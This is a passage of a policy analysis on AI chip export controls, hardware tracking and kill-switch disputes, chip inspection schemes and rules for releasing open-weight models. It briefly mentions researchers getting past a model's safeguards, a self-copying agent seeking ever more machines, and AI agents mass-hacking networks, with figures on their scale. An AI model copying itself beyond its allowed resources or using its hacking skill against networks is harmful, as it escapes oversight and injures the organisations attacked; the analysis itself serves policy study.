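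A process recipe would be more valuable. TSMC once made 7-nanometre chips with the same kind of machines that SMIC uses now. If TSMC's recipe helped SMIC raise its yield on Ascend-sized dies from 35% to 60%, SMIC would get about 70% more working dies from the same number of wafers. But TSMC has strong commercial reasons to keep its recipe secret, whatever governments decide.

Openness could also make it easier to remove limits that a manufacturer or government builds into a chip. If the limit is in an open driver, a user can delete it and rebuild the driver. Keeping the driver secret doesn't reliably protect the limit, though. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that lifted the restriction. By the following year, outside programmers had defeated similar limits on other cards.

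A limit in the firmware is harder to remove, even if the code is public. When an H100 starts up, one of its controllers checks that Nvidia has digitally signed the main management firmware. An owner could write a version without the limit, but the chip would not load it without a signature made with Nvidia's private key. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal the key, but it could reveal a mistake in the check. Manufacturers often burn the first piece of start-up code permanently into the chip, so they can't repair a flaw there in chips they have already sold, as has happened with Apple's phones.

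Someone who manufactures chips from an open design can leave out any limits built into the hardware. Doing so takes a factory, so the effectiveness of these limits depends more on controlling manufacturing than on keeping designs secret.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export controls on China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). According to the regulator, unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

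The suspicion stemmed from proposals and statements by US lawmakers. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

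Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against adding one, because hackers could find and use it. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the built-in access made people distrust it.

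Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They did not impose a general ban, but Business Standard cited a report that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all purchases of the chip.

Security was probably not Beijing's only reason. In January 2026 it asked some companies to halt orders for the stronger H200. Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026) linked the request to Beijing's wish to promote Chinese chips. That same month, China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. The United States later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had not delivered any when Engadget published *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy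 NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, Nvidia could add tracking, but that doesn't show that the H20 secretly had it.

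Outsiders have no good way to settle the question. Gu and colleagues studied the H100, which is from the same generation as the H20, by intercepting messages between the chip and its software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They couldn't even establish which of two controllers performs some of the main security functions, because Nvidia's engineers named one in a talk and the company named the other in its patents.

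Nvidia has released monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence that data centres can choose to install. Nvidia published the code of the part that runs on the customer's machines, so customers can see what data it sends out. But the software relies on an Nvidia service to check whether a GPU is genuine and unaltered, so a government that distrusts Nvidia would learn little from the result.

### How inspectors could check a chip

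Governments may need to trust each other's chips if they ever agree to limit AI. Under one proposal, AI chips would record what they have been used for, and inspectors would check the records. A country could defeat this by secretly altering its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests that inspectors review chip designs and test randomly chosen chips.

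Baker and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. The designer discloses the logic design and layout, publicly or only to the inspectors.
2. Inspectors pick finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
3. They compare the images with the layout, and work out whether the layout matches the logic design.
4. They search the logic design itself for backdoors and mistakes, using tests, simulated attacks and mathematical proofs.

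The last step is essential if the designer is under suspicion, because a backdoor in the original design would also appear in every faithful copy.

Stripping a chip destroys it, so the cost of inspection depends on how many chips the inspectors need. If 1% of a country's chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost $12 million. If only one chip in 10,000 had been altered, the same confidence would require a sample of about 30,000 chips, costing $1.2 billion. The smaller sample may be enough for an agreement on large training runs, since a country with a million chips would have to alter 10,000 of them, or 1%, to hide such a run.

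Inspecting a chip is slow because a modern one can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the security block, the part that checks firmware and signs records. They would also have to read the memory that holds the first start-up code, since malicious firmware could report that nothing was wrong.

This suggests opening up much less than a whole GPU. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, heavily tested designs for the security block, which companies could build into otherwise secret chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced an open design of this kind, Caliptra, in 2022. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the block controls the chip around it and isn't a decoy.

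Publishing only the security block would give a competitor little help in building a GPU. It could help an attacker find flaws, but independent experts could look for them too, before the design went into millions of chips. Baker and colleagues still expect that determined governments could evade on-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress. They propose instead that inspectors attach monitoring devices to the outside of the chips to record network traffic or power use. Both sides would have to examine those devices, but the GPU's design could stay secret.

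## Once weights are public, can control of chips limit the danger?

Controlling chips can limit how many copies of a published model a group runs and slow the training of successor models. It does little to stop someone who needs only eight GPUs and can easily rent, buy or smuggle that many. American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, but they still publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

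### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can influence AI more easily through its chips than through its data, methods or finished models. They point to four properties:

- Chips are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of them in a large building that draws a lot of power.
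- They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.
- Their supply is concentrated in a few companies.

The researchers rate computing power high on all four. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability. The excludability rating is too high for a model that anyone can download.

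Sastry and colleagues doubt that regulators could find every computer running a model, so their proposal focuses on monitoring the large projects that train models. They accept that this works less well for small deployments, "especially when model weights are readily available", and recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy. Most people who download an open model would fall under that exemption.

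The table applies the four properties to the hardware needs described earlier. The training column uses Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 and assumes, as before, that a B200 sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | Training a leading closed model | Fine-tuning an open model | Running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs needed | About 8,500 B200s for three months | One gaming card to two servers | One gaming card for Qwen3.8 27B, eight B300s for Kimi K3 |
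| Detectable | Yes | No, it looks like any other job | Only at very large scale |
| Excludable | Yes, few companies could supply the chips | Hardly, since many companies rent out servers | Hardly for one server, but yes for thousands |
| Quantifiable | Yes, and more computing usually means a stronger model | Yes, but the amount doesn't show what the model learned | Yes, but it doesn't show what the agents are doing |
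| Concentrated supply | Yes | Only for new chips | Only for new chips |

Training an open model usually falls between the first two columns. A company that rents out GPUs would notice an order for the roughly 900 B200s needed to train a model like GLM-5, but far more organisations can get 900 GPUs than 8,500.

### Eight, 100 and 10,000 GPUs

Suppose three groups have downloaded Kimi K3 and own different numbers of B300s. The first wants to break into company networks. Assume each attempt occupies one agent for a day and one in ten succeeds, as in AISI's test of K3 on a simulated network. The same GPUs could instead be used for AI research, such as training small experimental models or a new large one.

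| | 8 GPUs | 100 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 agents at once | 100 | 3,300 | 330,000 |
| Successful break-ins per day | 10 | 330 | 33,000 |
| Time to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | 30 days | 2.4 days | 35 minutes |
| Time to train a model like GLM-5 | 28 years | 2.2 years | 8 days |
| Rent per day | $670–2,100 | $8,400–26,000 | $0.8–2.6 million |
| Power, including cooling and other equipment | 22 kilowatts | 280 kilowatts | 28 megawatts |

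These figures are upper limits, because real companies defend their networks, nobody has a list of 330,000 easy targets, and large training runs lose time to faults. The proportions between the groups are still informative. All three groups have the same model, so their agents are equally skilled. The attack on Taiwan's government used up to eight agents at a time, so the smallest group could run a dozen such operations at once. It could not attack every hospital in a country on the same day or train a better model than K3.

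Chip control therefore limits the scale at which people can use a model much more than it limits access to the model. It helps most against mass hacking, a self-copying agent that needs ever more machines, and a rush to build stronger models. It helps least in biology, where one person asking one copy of a model for advice could be enough to cause harm.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Based on these numbers, those are the supply of chips by the thousand and the machines that make them.

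### American export controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek later used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for link speed, which brought the H800 under the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes slowly but has fast memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

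In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this exemption undercut the chip controls, since a country short of GPUs can download a model that someone else has already trained. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew most of it in November 2026.

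The US government changed its decisions about individual chips more than once. After it lifted its block on the H20 in July 2025, Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

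Beijing refused most deliveries of US-approved AI chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them to China on November 17, 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's sales in China were $2.4 billion in the preceding quarter.

### The rules in force

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, closes a long-standing gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a B300 chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

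| Transaction | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling Blackwell chips, such as the B300, to China | Banned |
| Selling H200s to China | The government can license sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The seller needs a licence, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| Supplying a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power | The seller needs a licence, and data centres already doing this have 90 days to get one |
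| Making advanced chips for a designer the US has not approved | The factory must presume that they are restricted AI chips, and has fewer ways than before to show otherwise |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 54,000 units, so about 220 B300s reach the threshold.

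That still lets Chinese customers do a lot with open models. With 220 B300s they could run about 7,300 K3 agents or fine-tune almost any model. Training a model like GLM-5 on those chips would take about a year. The threshold counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a big training run across several small ones. A company could still rent from several unconnected data centres to run agents.

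Congress may soon go further. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
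- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules.

### What the controls have achieved

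Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions after K3's launch. Companies have some reason to exaggerate such shortages, since a model looks more impressive if it was made with fewer chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which supports their claims.

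The controls are not the only cause, since Beijing itself turned away H200s in order to promote Chinese chips.

Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were about as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would provide roughly a seventh of the computing power that Epoch counted for all Chinese companies a year later. Epoch's count excludes smuggled chips.

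Court cases show how smugglers may work. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. In December 2026 American prosecutors accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that three executives were charged and links the case to earlier allegations about Super Micro servers. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

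Renting abroad may have mattered as much. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer told the publication that the training may have taken place outside China. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot got advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. It is unclear how much of the renting was illegal, and Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about past arrangements contestable.

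The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who might otherwise be less than half a year behind, but no one can reliably measure what the lag would have been without them. The controls have not stopped anyone from publishing weights. They may even have encouraged it, since a developer short of GPUs can publish its weights and rely on other companies' hardware to run the model. The controls, which were meant to hold back Chinese AI, may therefore have made more capable models available to everyone.

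### Checking who rents GPUs

Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies check their large customers, much as banks do. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The company verifies the customer's identity, its owners and the location of its parent company's headquarters.
2. It adds up the GPUs that the customer uses across all its accounts.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the company reports it or applies for a licence.
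4. It keeps watching for changes, such as a new owner or a customer that resells its capacity.

The November rule makes some of this compulsory. Overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). But the licence requirement applies only when a supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which gives customers a reason to hide behind shell companies and resellers, much as Huawei did to get wafers from TSMC.

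### Checking where chips are

A chip's location can reveal smuggling. According to Newsroom America, the draft Chip Security Act would allow three methods: inspecting facilities, accepting companies' written assurances, and having chips answer signals. The last is the strictest, and it could work like this:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
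3. The server times the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away.
4. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the location.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur were really in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, its reply to a test from Kuala Lumpur would take over 40 milliseconds and the chip would fail.

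A smuggler could also extract the secret key, which is difficult, or disconnect the chip from the internet. The owner of record would then have to explain the missing chip, but it would keep working unless its maker had designed it to stop without regular permission. Location checks also provide no information about customers who use a chip remotely, so they don't replace customer checks.

Although no law yet requires it, Nvidia announced on November 30 that companies outside the United States that mainly rent out GPUs would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for American government audits.

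### Reporting large training runs

The third proposal is that developers and cloud companies report any training run above a certain size. A cloud company can estimate the size by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The government could then ask the developer for safety tests before the model is finished, while officials can still prevent its release.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any very large clusters of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's threshold would not have covered the open models for which estimates exist. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than a tenth of that number of operations to train. A lower threshold could cover such models, at least in countries that adopted it, but no practical threshold would cover people who modify them. Fine-tuning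 GLM-5.2 on 10,000 examples takes about one fifty-millionth of 10²⁶ operations.

| Who | Customer checks | Location checks | Training reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company training a leading model on rented GPUs | Caught | Not relevant | Caught |
| A Chinese developer with thousands of smuggled GPUs | Missed | Caught, if the chips have to answer | Missed |
| A Chinese developer using Huawei chips | Missed | Missed | Missed |
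| A gang running an open model on one rented server | Missed, unless the checks cover small customers | Missed | Missed |
| A person with a gaming card | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### What the controls cost, and how long they can last

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, 220 B300s will soon be enough to train models that now take thousands. Supporters of chip controls reply that governments can update the thresholds, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, and that better methods also help the companies with the most chips. This reply is good if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but weaker if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough to break into a hospital's computers.

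China's own chips are a longer-term problem. Each restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei, and Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of their approach. For now, supply limits Huawei's sales more than demand does, so the MATCH Act would probably hold Huawei back more than another ban on Nvidia's exports would. If Huawei eventually makes enough chips, the United States will lose most of its influence over what China trains.

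Privacy is a harder problem, because stricter checks would catch more misuse but also intrude on more customers. The threshold of 220 B300s affects few customers, almost all of them companies. To find a gang using K3, cloud companies would have to check everyone who rents eight GPUs, including students, hospitals and political groups, and find out what they use them for. A government could use those records against its critics. The gang could still avoid the checks by buying a used server.

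Chip controls have large commercial costs. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. China's government has called the proposed American laws a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the controls fail to achieve their aims, at serious cost, and that the government should abandon them.

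Nvidia's Colette Kress, who was acting chief executive at the time, said the lost sales would not hurt total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for its newer chips. This is true only while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia may have no other buyers for the GPUs it can't sell to China, and it will have a much stronger reason to fight the rules.

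## What rules govern release, and should they be stricter?

As of December 2026, American developers can generally publish a model's weights without asking the government. EU law requires the developers of the most powerful models, open or closed, to test them and reduce their risks. China has drafted export controls that treat open-source releases more leniently. Requiring tests before release would be the easiest way to tighten these rules, because testing costs little compared with training a model and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. A ban on releasing weights would cost much more, and no country could make it work alone.

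### American law

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions in future, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic, calling for federal support for open models and leaving the decision to publish to their developers. Two weeks later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that a year earlier Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

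In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models with strong hacking skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and that the government has 30 days to examine a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the review does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

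Officials finished the detailed rules in August but kept them secret. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported that the review would leave out open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Mitchell reported that officials were considering adding them later (*SCOOP*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the rules covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

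Fortune (2026) points out that this exemption leaves the Chinese releases that worry Washington most outside the review. Some companies that work with open models also dislike the exemption, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has approved. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. If so, closed developers face something close to a licence, while a developer about to publish an equally capable open model faces no review. On safety grounds, the open model needs review more, since only the closed developer can fix a problem after release.

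Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model, whether or not its weights are open. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

Two Senate proposals would go further. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A separate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

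### The June order on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The legal site Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, and the government lifted the controls about three weeks later. Fable then returned for all users and Mythos for a limited group, according to the security company Corgea.

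The order's legality is doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule doesn't fit a hosted model, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The government has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

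Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the rule on foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

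Weights are easier to classify as technology, so sending unpublished weights to a foreign company is probably an export. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so publishing the weights changes their legal position. Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Export licensing can stop a seller from supplying a particular buyer, but a foreign user can download published weights from a server in a third country without going through a seller.

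A control would therefore have to apply before publication, so developers would need permission to post a file. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the one American export rule written specifically for weights, avoided the problem by covering only certain closed models.

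Corgea compares the June order to the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which collapsed because the people who obeyed them were the ones who least needed to be stopped. The comparison is fair as a warning about enforcement, but a model that builds exploits can also harm people who don't use it, whereas strong encryption mostly protects its users.

### The halted plan to restrict Chinese models

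After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that the administration still supported open weights and ordinary distillation but treated covert, large-scale distillation as theft.

Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, they dropped these ideas for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Zhou (2026) confirmed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had blacklisted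 nobody over distillation by mid-October.

The accusation was a poor basis for a safety policy. Moonshot denied it, and a Just Security article against banning Chinese models quotes Lambert's view that Fable probably came out too late to have contributed to K3. Anthropic had released Fable only about five weeks before K3's debut. Even if Moonshot did copy Fable, that would have no bearing on whether K3 is dangerous. The blacklist is also an awkward tool for addressing worries about what Americans download from a foreign company, since it restricts what they may supply to one.

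Zhou describes two narrower proposals in Congress. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, or models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning or distillation. The Senate provision could also cover American products such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, which rely on DeepSeek's. Both proposals could protect government systems from hidden flaws, but neither would stop criminals from using the same weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a third bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

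### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to do four things:

- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for obeying copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that publishes the weights and architecture under a genuinely open licence can skip the first two requirements, since outsiders can already examine the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

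The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means that their abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Openness lets people inspect a model but doesn't make its abilities less dangerous. Safeguards are also harder to put in place after an open release, according to the Act's preamble.

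The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimates given earlier, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both fall below that threshold. K3 has 104 billion active weights and would cross it with about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking when CAISI tested it, may also fall below the threshold, unless its extra post-training used a great deal of compute. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after it notices the danger.

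K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement, as K3's does.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model, because the developer of an open model can't easily monitor its use. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would matter to a company with European customers but would not delete the copies people already have.

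### China's draft export controls

China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than the dangers specific to advanced models. In July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

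The draft controls that followed on October 16 are much milder. They list 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to serve foreigners through a website or API. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

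K3 can therefore keep circulating, but a future model might need quick approval before its developer posts the weights, depending on the ministry's final wording. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the draft, so the new policy has not stopped releases so far.

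### What developers do without being told

Some developers publish safety frameworks that set the levels of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after concluding that the model was below its "High" level. These commitments vary between companies, and companies can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral's only published framework covered screening users' inputs. One company can therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

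Licences do little for safety because they would not deter criminals such as ransomware gangs. The conditions in Moonshot's licence for K3 protect the company's revenue, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the best-known example of voluntary caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company had trained the model to find security flaws, but its skill at exploiting them improved more than Z.ai had intended. Vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter and still offer their most capable hacking models only to organisations that register.

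The delay gave selected defenders a head start, but it doesn't seem to have made the model much safer, since Anthropic's researchers still got past its safeguards most of the time. Z.ai's example shows that developers can afford a short delay, because paying customers could use the model in the meantime, as they could with K3 and K3.1 Pro. If a law required such a delay, leading Chinese developers would have to do little more than they already do.

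### Six possible rules

| Rule | Harms it addresses | Could one country make it work? |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | None directly, but defenders and researchers benefit | Yes, there is nothing to enforce |
| Testing before release | Dangers that tests can detect, if someone acts on the results | Partly, for developers that do business there |
| Delayed or staged release | Mainly hacking, because defenders can fix flaws first | Partly, until a foreign developer publishes an equal model |
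| Vetted access to weights | Casual misuse and mass hacking | Only while no equal model is public |
| Capability thresholds | Whichever abilities the rule names, such as help with biological weapons | Only while no equal model is public |
| A ban on open weights | All misuse of future open models | No |

One country's release rules have limited effect because developers in several countries publish strong open models. In Artificial Analysis's November comparison, the best Chinese open model scored 46 and the best American one 31. An American ban on open releases would leave the best open models available and remove the main alternatives to them. China could do more, but by Raschka's measure, if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, the best new open model in early December would have been less than three months further behind the closed ones. The effect would probably grow over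 time, because American developers learn from Chinese releases.

It is also unclear how a ban would work in practice, a question Meyers (2026) raises in *Where the Weight Lies*. A government could order Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove certain models. Businesses and hobbyists would mostly comply, but criminals could keep using private copies. An earlier Just Security article argues similarly against export controls on open models and recommends deciding how to release each model based on its risks. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes an American ban on foreign open models because they are cheap, private and useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. But Uren expects frequent releases of highly capable open models to end because Beijing won't tolerate the danger for long either.

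Vetted access keeps weights from most criminals only if every approved user protects them. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Letting approved users work with the model on the developer's servers is safer but gives them less freedom.

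Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A useful test would measure what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests, audits that give testers full access to the weights, and new tests whenever the developer changes the model substantially.

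Testing helps only if a bad result has consequences, so it needs a threshold. Tse and colleagues would adjust theirs to how well society can defend itself. For instance, a model with some skill in biology that would be unacceptable today might be acceptable if DNA companies screened every order. Their list of risks that open release worsens omits loss of control because substantial evidence is lacking, so their thresholds for open models mainly address misuse.

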